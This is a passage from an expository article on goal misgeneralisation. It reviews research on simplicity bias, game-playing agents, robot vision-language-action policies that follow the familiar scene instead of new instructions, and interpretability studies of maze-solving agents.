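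Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, tested this idea on image classifiers, which label pictures and do not act. They trained the networks on pictures of simple objects in which colour, size, shape and orientation indicated the correct label equally well, then showed them pictures in which these cues disagreed. Three very different kinds of network all relied mainly on colour, and repeating the training ten times with different starting weights made little difference.

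Scimeca and colleagues measured how simple each cue was by finding the smallest network of a given type that could learn to label pictures by it. They measured this separately from networks' preferences, since it would be circular to call colour "simple" just because networks prefer it.

| Cue | Adjustable numbers needed |
|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 |
| Size | 4,600 |
| Shape | 17,600 |
| Orientation | More than 273,000 |

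The networks' preferences largely followed this order. The researchers also altered the weights of networks that relied on one cue, then retrained them. Networks that had relied on colour returned to it even after large changes, while those that had relied on other cues gradually shifted to colour. This supports the idea that more settings of a network's weights produce a simple rule than a complex one.

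By this measure, colour is about 15 times simpler than shape, yet Brown and Young's agents usually followed shape. Shape may have been easier to learn in their mazes, where a cross always has the same size and orientation, so a network could detect it with a small fixed pattern. Scimeca and colleagues' shapes came in many sizes, orientations and positions. This explanation is a guess, because nobody has measured the complexity of the maze cues in the same way.

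Image classifiers also don't rely on shape, texture and colour in one fixed order. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy a network lost. A standard network kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away surface texture, but only 28% when they scrambled small parts of the shape. Better training raised the 28% to 62%. Networks trained on everyday photographs relied most on shape, those trained on medical images relied most on colour, and those trained on satellite and aerial images relied more on texture.

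Burgert and colleagues also distinguish between preferring a cue and relying on it. A network may follow a cue in a forced choice because the cue stands out, even if the network relies more on another cue in ordinary images. The maze tests are forced choices, so they measure preference. They do not show how well an agent that prefers crosses would perform if every object had the same shape.

### Simplicity and the amount of training

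A preference for simplicity need not mean that the simplest rule always wins. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, describe learning as a trade-off between how long a rule is and how well it predicts. For *N* training examples, the cost of a rule is

cost = L + N × D

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, and D is the average number of extra bits needed for each example because the rule predicts imperfectly. The learner chooses the rule with the lowest total cost.

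Suppose, with invented numbers, that a colour rule takes 10 bits to describe and wastes 0.1 bits per example, while a shape rule takes 60 bits and wastes none. After 100 examples, the total is 20 bits for the colour rule and 60 for the shape rule. The totals are equal at 500 examples, and beyond that the shape rule has the lower total. In experiments with coloured handwritten digits, neural networks moved from one feature to another as the amount of data grew, much as the theory predicted.

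The ball is the only red object in every room where the household robot trains, so neither "fetch the red thing" nor "fetch the red ball" makes errors, and D is zero for both. If "fetch the red thing" is shorter for this learner, its length plus D stays lower however many such rooms the robot sees.

A preference for simplicity can also be useful. Marty and colleagues added a small watermark to every picture of a digit. The watermarks helped to predict the label but were complicated to learn and unreliable in new conditions. With moderate amounts of data, networks learned the shapes of the digits. With more data, it became worthwhile to learn the watermarks too, which made the networks perform worse when conditions changed. So a learner that follows an unintended cue may have found a rule that is either too simple or too complex.

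Evidence from agents is more recent. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, trained agents to find cheese in an open grid of 11 squares by 11. In the runs they studied most closely, the cheese was in the top left corner in 40% of the episodes and at a random spot in the rest. The agents typically went through three stages:

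- They moved up or left at random, wherever the cheese was.
- They headed for the corner, passing through the cheese if it lay on the way.
- They went straight to the cheese.

The changes between stages were fairly sudden. The researchers also estimated each policy's complexity using the local learning coefficient, which is roughly low when many nearby settings of the network's weights do almost equally well. Across 25 agents, the average rose from 28 in the first stage to 126 in the second and 329 in the third.

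Their theory gives a condition for when a learner stays with the simpler of two policies:

difference in complexity > (n / log n) × difference in average reward

Here *n* is the number of episodes so far. As *n* grows, even a small loss of reward eventually outweighs a large difference in complexity. If training had stopped during the second stage, the agent would have gone to the corner instead of seeking the cheese. Longer training corrected this because the cheese was elsewhere in many episodes.

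This is good evidence that agents can learn simple policies before complex ones. But the theorem applies to an idealised learner, and Elliott and colleagues acknowledge its exact relation to ordinary training is unknown. Their experiments used one very simple world, and they chose the settings for the 25 agents because most runs with those settings showed both changes.

Their measure also differs from the everyday sense of "simple". During the third stage, the complexity estimate slowly fell although the agents' behaviour hardly changed, apparently because the networks were finding simpler ways to carry out the same policy. A rule that takes few words to state may therefore be complicated for a network, or vice versa. Marty and colleagues similarly note that the length of a rule depends on what is already built into the learner.

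Engineers can change which features a network learns easily. *Neural Redshift* (2024) reports an experiment with coloured digits in which researchers varied the scale of a network's activation functions, the curves that turn each neuron's input into its output. The network learned colour more easily at low scales and the digit more easily at intermediate ones. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) links the usual preference for simple functions to ReLU, a common activation function, and identifies tasks where a different preference works better.

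A simpler rule is also not guaranteed to work better in new situations. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) surveys attempts to explain the success of neural networks by their tendency to learn simple models. Older theory includes a proof that connects the simplicity of a whole class of models with how well they generalise, but the newer explanations concern the simplicity of an individual trained model, for which no such proof exists.

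A reader of the online post about CoinRun raised a different objection, that the order in which an agent learns things may matter more than how simple they are. Brown and Young's results give this some support. If an agent always learned the simplest rule that fitted its whole training history, it would learn the same rule whichever goal came first. But when two goals shared a feature, reversing their order could change what the agent valued. Simplicity may influence which feature an agent learns first, but what it has already learned then affects what it learns next.

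## Do agents built on pretrained models do the same?

Brown and Young's agents had no experience before their first maze, so whatever they treated as alike came from the design of their networks and from the mazes. Many newer agents start from a model trained on large collections of text and images. Before it controls anything, the model links the word "ball" to balls of every colour and "tomato" to tomatoes. This knowledge could keep the household robot from fetching a tomato. But the model also brings associations that the robot's trainers never taught or checked, and some of them will not fit the world the robot acts in.

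Developers turn such a model into an agent by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller, more specialised dataset, such as recordings of people playing a game or steering a robot. A robot policy made this way is called a vision-language-action model, or VLA, and it turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights that store the model's earlier associations, so it can damage those associations.

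### A campfire in an unfamiliar game

Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 follows instructions in three-dimensional video games. It receives images of the screen and produces text, which a program converts into key presses and mouse movements. The developers made the agent from Gemini Flash-Lite, a small version of Google's general-purpose model (SIMA Team, 2025).

Most of the fine-tuning data came from people playing games. Some players described their own actions afterwards. Others worked in pairs, with one giving instructions and the other carrying them out. A larger Gemini model then added written reasoning and dialogue to a small number of good recordings. The developers mixed in some of Gemini's original training material to preserve its other abilities. Finally, the agent practised tasks with checkable results and received rewards for completing them.

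The developers then tested the agent in two games that they had kept out of all this training: ASKA, a Viking survival game, and Minecraft, where they used 50 types of task from the MineDojo test suite. They compared SIMA 2 with SIMA 1, an earlier agent that had learned its words only from descriptions of gameplay. In Minecraft, SIMA 1 completed tasks of two types, harvesting dirt and fighting spiders, while SIMA 2 completed tasks of 26 types. In ASKA, SIMA 1 could do little more than open the map or pick up an object right beside it.

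SIMA 1 and SIMA 2 had both encountered campfires in their training games. When told to find one in ASKA, where campfires look different, SIMA 1 struggled. SIMA 2 looked around, said a distant object might be a campfire, walked up to it and reported that it had found one. SIMA 2 also followed kinds of instructions that were not in its gameplay data. When told to go to the house coloured like a ripe tomato, it went to a red house. When given an axe emoji followed by a tree emoji, it chopped down a tree.

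Google DeepMind's public announcement, *SIMA 2* (2025), says that the agent can apply its understanding of "mining" in one game to "harvesting" in another. It does not name the games or give any results for this example. If the transfer occurred, it could have come from practice in the first game, or from Gemini's pretraining on text that used the two words in similar contexts. Testing an agent with the same pretraining but no practice at mining would help to separate these explanations.

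The comparison with SIMA 1 has a similar weakness, because the developers also changed the training data and added a game. It shows that the newer agent generalises better but not how much of the improvement comes from pretraining. Minecraft is also a less strict test than ASKA, which has been on sale only since June 2024. People have written about Minecraft at length, and Gemini was probably trained on much of that writing.

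Pretraining did not teach the models the movements needed to play. Without fine-tuning on gameplay, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded at 3.2% of the tasks in the training games, and the larger Gemini Pro at 7.0%. People new to a game also found the tasks hard. On their first attempts, people who knew video games but not Minecraft or ASKA succeeded at about 19% of a sample of the Minecraft tasks and 32% of a sample of the ASKA tasks. The SIMA Team warns against comparing these figures closely with the agent's, because people more often ran out of time while agents more often explored badly.

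### Newer agents in unfamiliar games

New levels of a familiar game are a weaker test of generalisation than a new game, where the same key may do something else and the objective may differ. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) therefore treats success in unseen games separately from success in held-out levels.

Several agents from 2026 have passed some version of this test. *NitroGen* (2026) reports training a model on 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games. In unseen games, its success rate was up to 52% higher, in relative terms, than that of models trained from scratch. *GameWAM* (2026) moved an agent from Minecraft to VoxeLibre, a similar block game, without further training. Over 20 attempts at each task, it chopped down a tree 85% of the time and placed a block 80%, but killed a cow only 10%. The success rates do not show why the other attempts at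 the cow failed. An agent that attacked a sheep would have extended "cow" too far, while one that chased the cow and missed would have had a capability failure.

The number of games with suitable recordings limits this kind of training. *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026) addresses this by having an AI coding agent write new games that exercise a chosen skill, along with instructions and programs that check for success. This gives trainers more control over what varies, though the coding agent may introduce regularities of its own.

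General-purpose models can now also play a game without being fine-tuned on it if they act by writing programs. Engadget's *Google Gemini 4 agents just beat Minecraft with no human intervention* reports that four Gemini 4 agents finished the game in October 2026 by defeating its final dragon. They took about 27 hours, wrote and ran 2,783 programs, and died 605 times. The result shows that an agent can use knowledge from pretraining to get through thousands of dependent steps when something else handles the movements. It does not show that the agents could have played with a keyboard and mouse, as SIMA 2 does, because an existing software library translated their programs into the player's movements.

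### A bathroom for one

Knowledge from elsewhere can also be wrong for the world an agent is in. An early example comes from *Generative Agents* (2023), which simulated a town with 25 characters. A language model chose each character's actions using written descriptions and memories. The characters planned their days, talked to one another and spread the news of a Valentine's Day party.

The town's college dormitory had a bathroom for one person, but some characters went in while someone else was inside. According to the researchers, the characters treated it like other dormitory bathrooms, which usually hold several people. A few characters also entered shops that had closed at about five o'clock.

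Nobody had trained the characters to share bathrooms. The designers had written "dorm bathroom", and the language model assumed, from what it had learned about dormitories, that several people could use it at once. That is true of many real dormitories, but this bathroom was for one person. The researchers suggested renaming it a "one-person bathroom". If the characters then waited outside, that would support the explanation. If they still walked in, they might have been ignoring whether a room was occupied. The researchers report no such test and do not say how often the error occurred.

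In the same town, a character called Yuriko made a similar mistake when she described her neighbour Adam Smith as an economist who had written *The Wealth of Nations*. The designers had given the neighbour a common name, which the language model connected with the eighteenth-century author.

These errors differ from those of the maze agents, whose training did not establish whether yellow or the line mattered. Here the model already had a firm expectation, and the description of the town did not contradict it. An accurate label might be enough to correct such an error, whereas the maze agents would need new training.

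### Robot tests that repeat the training tasks

Developers often test vision-language-action models (VLAs) on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Typical instructions are to put a bowl on a stove or a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. Developers fine-tune a pretrained VLA on demonstrations of the tasks and then test it. Leading policies succeed more than 90% of the time.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, point out that the test tasks are the training tasks with the objects moved by amounts too small to notice. They built altered versions and tested three VLAs: OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5. In one test, they replaced the salad dressing with a tin of alphabet soup but left the instruction unchanged, and the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the dressing without replacing it, the arm closed its gripper on empty air. Replacing the instruction with "xxx" barely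 changed the arm's movements.

These examples need careful reading because the fine-tuning demonstrations never taught the policies to stop, which would have been the right response when the bottle was gone or the instruction was meaningless. The soup example shows that the arm would apply the practised movement to another object, but not that it would choose soup over salad dressing if both were there.

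Changes that still allowed a correct action are more informative. As Zhou and colleagues moved an object further from its usual place, the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero just beyond 0.2 simulator units, and that of π0.5 fell to zero beyond about 0.4. The policies also failed when the task changed, even on new tasks made of familiar parts. One policy could put a bowl on a stove and could turn the stove on, but it failed when told to do both in a single instruction.

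Earlier policies had been similarly insensitive to the words in their instructions. In *Investigating the Role of Instruction Variety and Task Difficulty*, Parekh, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024) replaced those words with random ones. One simulated policy's success rate on the easiest tasks fell from 82.7% to 56.7%, still far above chance. However, the researchers left pictures of the objects to be moved in the instructions, so a policy could legitimately infer part of the task.

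### Following the scene instead of the instruction

Researchers can test whether a policy follows words by giving it a new instruction that it could carry out in a familiar scene. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Vision Overrides Language*, after measuring how well VLAs performed the ordinary LIBERO tasks with no instruction.

LIBERO has four groups of tasks, and the results differed sharply between them. The figures are success rates in per cent.

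| Policy | Input | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | Images and instruction | 97.6 | 98.4 | 97.9 | 94.5 | 97.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Images only | 83.2 | 98.2 | 10.0 | 85.0 | 69.1 |
| π0 | Images and instruction | 96.8 | 98.8 | 95.8 | 85.2 | 94.2 |
| π0 | Images only | 28.0 | 26.8 | 3.4 | 15.6 | 18.5 |
| π0.5 | Images and instruction | 98.8 | 98.2 | 98.0 | 92.4 | 96.9 |
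| π0.5 | Images only | 68.2 | 56.6 | 10.2 | 71.6 | 51.7 |

OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA with improved fine-tuning, did almost as well on the Object tasks without being told what to do. It could do this because nearly every task outside the Goal group has its own scene, so recognising the scene is enough to identify the task. The ten Goal tasks all take place in the same scene, so the images do not show which one the arm should carry out. Without instructions, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 succeeded on almost exactly a tenth of the Goal trials, the same rate as a policy that always performed one of the ten tasks.

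Fang and colleagues then wrote 50 new tasks for the LIBERO scenes, called LIBERO-CF. CF stands for "counterfactual", because the instructions ask for something other than what the demonstrations in each scene showed. Some instructions name an object that had only been in the background, and others name one that was absent from fine-tuning. The researchers ran each task 50 times and recorded whether the gripper touched the requested object, whether it touched the old task's object, and whether the robot completed the new task or the old one. The table gives the percentages, averaged over four groups of new tasks.

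| Policy | Touches requested object | Touches old task's object | Completes requested task | Completes old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 83.6 | 0.4 | 78.6 |
| π0 | 28.8 | 63.0 | 9.6 | 45.0 |
| π0.5 | 30.8 | 65.6 | 13.2 | 60.9 |
| X-VLA | 37.3 | 56.1 | 13.8 | 39.3 |

An arm can touch both objects in one attempt, so the percentages can add up to more than 100. The last column distinguishes unintended generalisation from a capability failure. When asked for something new, π0.5 completed the old task in 60.9% of attempts. X-VLA was one exception on the tasks with several steps, where it completed the requested task in 47.6% of attempts and the old one in only 9.1%.

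Fang and colleagues next removed the old task's object from one group of scenes and kept the new instructions. Averaged over the first three policies, contact with the requested object rose from 39.0% to 64.4%, and success rose from 20.0% to 40.0%. Many of the earlier failures were therefore not caused by an inability to recognise or grasp the requested object. The researchers conclude that the old object attracts the policy. But removing it also makes the scene look less like the one in the demonstrations, so the policy may have been responding to the whole scene rather than to that object. Replacing the old object with another of similar size would help to distinguish these two explanations.

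The pattern also appeared on a real robot arm. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of one task in each scene and one demonstration of each of two others. One scene held three identical cups, and the task with 20 demonstrations was to pick up the middle one. The arm went for the middle cup in eight of ten attempts when told to take the left cup, and in seven of ten when told to take the right cup. In another scene, π0.5 had been trained to put an apple and then a banana on a tray. When told to put only the apple on the tray, it often added the banana.

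### Amplifying the instruction

The correction that Fang and colleagues propose, Counterfactual Action Guidance, leaves the policy's weights alone. At each step, it calculates two actions from the same images. One uses the instruction (a_cond) and the other does not (a_uncond). The difference between them estimates what the words contribute, and the method enlarges it:

a = a_uncond + ω (a_cond − a_uncond)

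With ω = 1, this gives the policy's ordinary action. In an invented example, positive values mean movement towards the requested object and negative values towards the old one. The policy would move the arm by −10 millimetres without an instruction and by −2 with it, so the instruction adds 8, but the arm still moves towards the old object. Setting ω to 1.5 gives −10 + 1.5 × 8 = 2, and the arm moves towards the requested object.

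The action without an instruction can come from the same policy with its text input left blank, or from a second policy trained on images alone. These are the results for π0.5 on the new tasks, in per cent.

| Method | Touches requested object | Touches old task's object | Completes requested task | Completes old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 30.8 | 65.6 | 13.2 | 60.9 |
| Same policy, text left blank | 40.5 | 59.8 | 16.8 | 43.5 |
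| Second policy, images only | 46.3 | 52.2 | 21.7 | 36.2 |

Even with the better version, π0.5 touched the old object more often than the requested one. Part of the fall in the last column came from attempts in which the arm completed neither task. On OpenVLA-OFT, where the words contribute little, the better version raised contact with the requested object only from 4.7% to 11.3%. A larger ω strengthens the effect of the words but also pushes the arm's movements away from those it has practised, and beyond some point the arm becomes less accurate.

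On the real arm, the method raised contact with the requested object by 9.4 percentage points on average and success by 17.2. It helped less with the identical cups. When told to take the left one, the arm still went for the middle cup in seven of ten attempts. More demonstrations of taking the left cup also helped. With none, both the uncorrected and corrected policies failed every time. With one, the uncorrected policy succeeded in one of ten attempts and the corrected policy in three. With two, the uncorrected policy succeeded in four and the corrected policy in eight.

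As an alternative, Fang and colleagues fine-tuned a version of π0.5 with the instruction randomly left out of some examples, so that one policy could produce actions both with and without an instruction. This training made the policy rely even more on the scene. In the spatial tasks, contact with the requested object fell from 39.3% to 9.5%, even with the correction applied.

### When the words select a familiar task

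These policies do take some account of language. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 381 attempts by a fine-tuned π0.5 at altered LIBERO tasks. The model repeated the original task in 52% of attempts and performed another task from its demonstrations in 15%. Including mixtures of the two, 69% of attempts followed a familiar behaviour. Another 27% met the changed requirement at least approximately, and only 4% failed without a recognisable aim.

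In the Goal scene, a new instruction often made the arm switch to another demonstrated task that was also wrong. These switches show that the instruction affected which task the arm performed, but the words worked like a label for a stored routine rather than a description of what to do.

The policy also used its cameras while carrying out the routine. When Chen and colleagues moved a target by ten centimetres, the arm followed it. In nine more attempts, they swapped two objects and then shifted them. Each time, the arm tracked the object that was now roughly where the old target had been, not the one the instruction named. Zhou and colleagues explained their own results by suggesting that the policies replay memorised movements. Chen and colleagues' findings narrow that explanation, because a pure replay could not have followed the shifted object.

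The demonstrations allow all of this because the scene and the instruction nearly always occur together, as red, round and by-the-door do in the household robot's training rooms. In most of LIBERO, either one is enough to identify the task. Chen and colleagues express this with conditional entropy, a measure of how uncertain the task T remains once a cue is known:

H(T | instruction) ≈ 0 and H(T | scene) ≈ 0

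A policy can fit such data perfectly by working out what the instruction refers to in the current scene, by matching the instruction to the nearest familiar one, or by recognising the scene. Adding more demonstrations of the same kind cannot distinguish between these strategies.

Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFollow*, tried to remove the ambiguity from training. They calculate that in LIBERO, the scene leaves an average of 0.88 bits of uncertainty about the task. Nearly all of this comes from the ten Goal tasks, which are a quarter of the tasks and contribute ¼ × log₂ 10 = 0.83 bits. In their own set of 75 tasks, up to 16 share a scene and the uncertainty is 3.78 bits, so a policy can learn these tasks only by using the instruction.

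They fine-tuned nine robot policies on this set and scored how far each one attempted the instructed task, whether or not the movement succeeded. π0.5 had the best average score. Its scores out of 100 were as follows.

| What the instruction specifies | Familiar scene and instruction | Objects exchanged | New combination of familiar words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | 99.1 | 45.5 | 58.0 |
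| Properties such as colour and size | 100.0 | 77.5 | 32.4 |
| The path or final orientation | 85.0 | 66.9 | 30.0 |
| Order, negation and conditions | 84.1 | 34.0 | 33.6 |

The policy did use the instructions, since its average over all the tests fell from 55.7 to 12.3 when the text was left blank. Yet it often failed when familiar words appeared in new combinations. Because the tasks required language, the policy could not rely on doing what each scene usually calls for, but it could still complete all 75 tasks by learning a routine for each sentence. Guo and colleagues also tried stronger pretrained models and a form of guidance similar to Fang and colleagues', but neither solved the problem. Their training set was small, with 50 demonstrations of each task, and a wider range of sentences might make memorising them harder, as it did for the agents that learned "not".

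### What fine-tuning undoes

Forgetting partly explains why these failures occur in models that could already connect words with pictures. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) states that fine-tuning VLAs on robot data causes them to lose much of their original ability with images and language. Its remedy is to merge the weights of the fine-tuned policy with those of the original model, without further training.

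SIMA 2 lost some of Gemini's abilities, even though its developers kept some of Gemini's original training data in the mixture to limit forgetting. After all stages of training, the agent scored 8.4% lower than the original model on a programming test, 15.4% lower on a mathematics test and 19.5% lower on a science test. The SIMA Team calls this a minor regression. These tests are weak evidence of whether the agent still recognises a campfire.

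Forgetting cannot be the whole explanation, because some of the knowledge survives but goes unused. In one of Fang and colleagues' scenes, fine-tuning had included a cup but no Rubik's Cube or basketball. When told to pick up the new objects, π0.5 succeeded in five of ten attempts with the cube and six of ten with the basketball, so it must have learned what those words meant before fine-tuning. In four of its five failures with the cube, it reached for the cup.

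Robot data also do little to train a policy to use its existing knowledge. An instruction typically names the task once and stays the same while the arm makes hundreds of small movements. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) suggests that the words may therefore serve mainly to identify the task, without teaching the policy how language should shape its movements. *Flatness Preserves Instruction Following in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that when demonstrations are few and a familiar scene is paired with a familiar instruction that never accompanied it in fine-tuning, the policy performs a task it has practised instead of the one requested.

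Most of this evidence concerns policies fine-tuned on a few dozen tasks, so it may exaggerate the problem in policies with much broader training. The strongest evidence for this is *π0.7* (2026), which describes a later model in the same series as π0 and π0.5, trained on a wide range of robots, tasks and places. Its developer, Physical Intelligence, tested it on two tasks that contradicted its training data. In the demonstrations, rubbish went into the bin and dishes into a tub, and the first task was to do the reverse. The data also showed robots moving food from a fridge to a microwave but never the other way, and the second task was to move food from the microwave to the fridge. π0.7 did much better than π0.5 and π0.6 on both tasks.

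For the food task, the robot needed both the instruction and a second model, which generated pictures of what the scene should look like after each step. That model had learned from web images, so it supplied some of the general knowledge missing from the robot data. Two tasks are also a small sample, and the robot model's own developers chose them.

On the same two tasks, the older models π0.5 and π0.6 also struggled to go against the habits in their data, even though both had broad training. *Scale Up Strategically* (2026) likewise cites earlier work in which pretrained robot policies followed whatever stood out visually instead of the instruction. Narrow fine-tuning is therefore not the only cause, although it probably makes the problem worse. It is also common, since a buyer who wants a robot for one kitchen or warehouse will often fine-tune it on a handful of local tasks. To measure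 the harm, researchers could give a single policy the same new instructions before and after fine-tuning on LIBERO.

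## Has the agent learned a rule, a goal or a set of cues?

When π0.5 reaches for the middle cup after an instruction to take the left one, at least three descriptions fit. The policy may be applying a rule, such as "in this scene, take the middle cup". It may have the goal of holding the middle cup. Or the table, the cups and the words may be separate cues that each push the arm in some direction, with the strongest push determining the movement. These descriptions lead to different predictions about what the policy will do in other situations.

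Take a household robot that has fetched something red in every test so far.

| If the robot has learned | Then we should see |
|---|---|
| A rule: "fetch anything red" | The same response to every red object, near or far, by the door or in a corner |
| A goal: a red object in the middle of the floor | New routes when furniture blocks the old one, and a second attempt if the object rolls away |
| A set of cues: redness, roundness and position each add some weight | Differences of degree, such as fetching a tomato by the door but leaving one in the far corner |

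The three descriptions can overlap, since a cue may determine which of two goals an agent pursues. Consistent behaviour can also fit more than one of them. For example, Brown and Young's maze agents ranked objects consistently, which could reflect a goal or a weighted sum of cues. An observer can describe any regular behaviour as a rule, but it is harder to tell whether anything inside the agent corresponds to the description. Researchers can sometimes find out by reading the policy, or by changing one part of it and watching what the agent does.

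### A policy that people can read

A policy is easiest to read when it is a decision tree, like the one that determined what the creature in *Black & White* ate. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) presents SYMPOL, a method that trains such a tree directly by reinforcement learning. The usual alternative is to train a neural network and then build a tree that imitates it, but the imitation can be poor. On a pendulum-balancing task, a network scored −191 on average, a small tree copied from it scored −1,251, and SYMPOL's tree scored −323. Because SYMPOL's tree itself controls the agent, anyone who reads it is reading the actual policy. After pruning, SYMPOL's trees had about 50 nodes on average, counting both questions and actions.

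The researchers used SYMPOL on DistShift, a small grid world in which the agent has to avoid lava and reach a goal square. In training, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The agent solved the task every time, but its tree did little more than stop it from stepping into lava and keep an empty square on its left, which made it follow the wall. In that one layout, following the wall leads to the goal.

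When Marton and colleagues moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck, as expected from its tree. Neural network policies failed in the same way, but nobody could have predicted this from their weights. The researchers then trained a new tree with the goal and lava in random positions. The new tree included steps for recognising the goal and walking into it, and it solved the altered worlds.

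Marton and colleagues present the first tree as a case of goal misgeneralisation. By Langosco and colleagues' definition, it looks more like a capability failure, because an agent that gets stuck is not competently pursuing anything. The agent fails because its tree contains reactions to nearby squares but no target, so it would be misleading to say that the agent had the wrong goal.

Trees work best when their inputs fall into distinct categories, such as the contents of a grid square. In a spacecraft-landing task, SYMPOL scored −57 and a neural network scored 241. Each question in a tree also concerns only one input, and a single pixel from a robot's camera reveals very little about what is in front of the robot.

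### Regular behaviour without a stored rule

A neural network may contain no explicit rule, even if it behaves as though it follows one. Cognitive scientists have argued about this since the 1980s, using English past tenses as their test case. Young children first use a few past tenses correctly, including irregular ones such as "went". Later they also say "goed", an error they mostly stop making after some years. They are unlikely to have copied "goed" from adults, so many researchers took it as evidence that children had learned the rule "add -ed" and were applying it too widely.

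*On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (Rumelhart and McClelland, 1986) described a network that made similar errors. It had 460 input units for the sounds of a verb and 460 output units for the sounds of its past tense. Every input was connected to every output, giving 211,600 adjustable weights, which all started at zero. Whenever an output unit was wrong, the learning procedure slightly changed its weights from the active inputs.

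The researchers first trained the network on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, for ten rounds. They then added 410 verbs, 334 of them regular, and continued for 190 rounds. Performance on the common irregular verbs dropped at once. From about round 11 to round 30, their "-ed" forms were on average stronger than the correct forms, which then gradually recovered. When tested on verbs that were not in its training set, the network produced "digged" and "catched", and it produced both "clinged" and "clung" for "cling".

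These errors occur because all the verbs share the same weights. Training on hundreds of regular verbs strengthens the connections that add "-ed", and an irregular verb with similar sounds activates many of the same connections. Brown and Young's maze agents generalised similarly, as training on a red cross also raised the value of a red ring. Rumelhart and McClelland compared their network to a honeycomb, whose regular shape can be described by a rule even though the wax contains no such rule. The shape comes from balls of wax pressing against one another.

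*On Language and Connectionism* (Pinker and Prince, 1988) raised eight objections to the network, including that it could not represent certain words, did not master the past tense, and could learn rules that exist in no human language. The network's results give some support to the second objection. When Rumelhart and McClelland tested it on 72 new regular verbs, its clear responses included the correct form for 60 of them, but for "mail" it also produced "membled", an error they thought people were unlikely to make. Pinker and Prince also rejected the network as an explanation of the stages that children go through. Its performance dropped when Rumelhart and McClelland enlarged the vocabulary from 10 verbs to 420 in one step, and they had acknowledged that this exaggerated how abruptly a child's experience changes.

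Pinker and Prince also describe three ways a network might relate to a rule. It might be the hardware that carries out the rule, as circuits run a computer program. It might replace the rule, which would then only roughly summarise what the network does. Or it might work with different symbols and operations from those a linguist would have proposed. The same possibilities apply to a trained robot, and a list of its mistakes will not usually show which one applies.

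The dispute was never clearly settled. In a later letter, Pinker and Prince wrote that they had never claimed such networks could not, in principle, learn the past tense, and that their concern was how people learn it. McClelland and Patterson compared the two sides' predictions. If children learn a symbolic rule, they should acquire it suddenly and apply it regardless of a verb's sound or meaning. McClelland and Patterson report that children instead learn gradually and are sensitive to both. McClelland had a stake in the dispute because he had helped invent the network. Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) found it unclear who had won, but noted that research on language had absorbed many of the network's central ideas.

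The past-tense network is a useful counterexample for trained agents. An agent can extend a lesson too far in an orderly way, as if applying a rule, when it has only a large set of shared weights.

### Inferring a goal from behaviour

Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralisation takes a different approach and asks whether an agent's path is more probable for an agent with some goal or for a mere device. If the goal account does better, the same calculation indicates which goal:

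η(R | τ) ∝ p(τ | R) · η(R)

The probability of goal *R* given the path τ is proportional to the path's probability under that goal multiplied by the goal's prior weight. Langosco and colleagues note that a common choice is to make a path's probability proportional to exp(*R*(τ)), so that paths with more reward are more probable.

Suppose a mouse runs past the cheese to the corner of a maze. In this invented example, the path has a probability of 0.001 if the mouse's goal is the cheese and 0.1 if its goal is the corner. If both goals were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the goal is the corner is now 0.1/0.101, or about 99%. In the next maze, the mouse stops at the cheese, and the calculation favours the cheese just as strongly. Each answer is reasonable for its own path, but together they raise the question of whether the mouse has a single goal. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge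 that the division into agents and devices is restrictive, and that a system made up of several agents, for example, does not fit it naturally.

Their CoinRun agent shows that even two parts of one network can differ in what they learn. They trained it with an actor-critic method, in which the network has two outputs. The actor gives the probability of each action, and the critic estimates how much reward is still to come. During training, the agent comes to take an action more often if it turns out better than the critic estimated. After training, only the actor affects what the agent does.

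To find out what the critic had learned, the researchers compared its estimates for 950 images from different stages of the game, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. In levels where the agent could pass through the end wall, the estimates peaked at the wall, but the actor always carried on past it.

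During training the wall was solid, so moving right always ended at the wall and nothing made the two outputs conflict. "The agent's goal is the wall" would describe the critic, and "the agent's goal is to move right" would describe the actor. The conflict is between the actor, which chooses the movements, and the critic, which only helped to train it. It does not show two tendencies competing to control the same movement, which would require evidence from inside the actor.

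### The cheese and the corner

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for such evidence in one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents. The agent's network has 3.5 million adjustable numbers. During training, the cheese was somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right of the maze.

To study the agent's behaviour, the researchers first ran it in 10,000 mazes and kept 5,239 in which the cheese lay outside that block and the agent had to choose between the way to the cheese and the way to the corner. It reached the cheese in about 71% of these. So neither "go to the corner" nor "go to the cheese" describes its behaviour well, though an agent that chose at random each time could produce a similar mixture.

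Mini and colleagues used three distances to predict the agent's choice: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and both the straight-line and walking distances from the cheese to the square where the two routes parted. Their predictions were correct 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always predicting the cheese. The straight-line distance to that square mattered even after they controlled for the walking distance. Cheese just behind a wall therefore attracted the agent more than the length of the walk would suggest, as one would expect of a visual cue.

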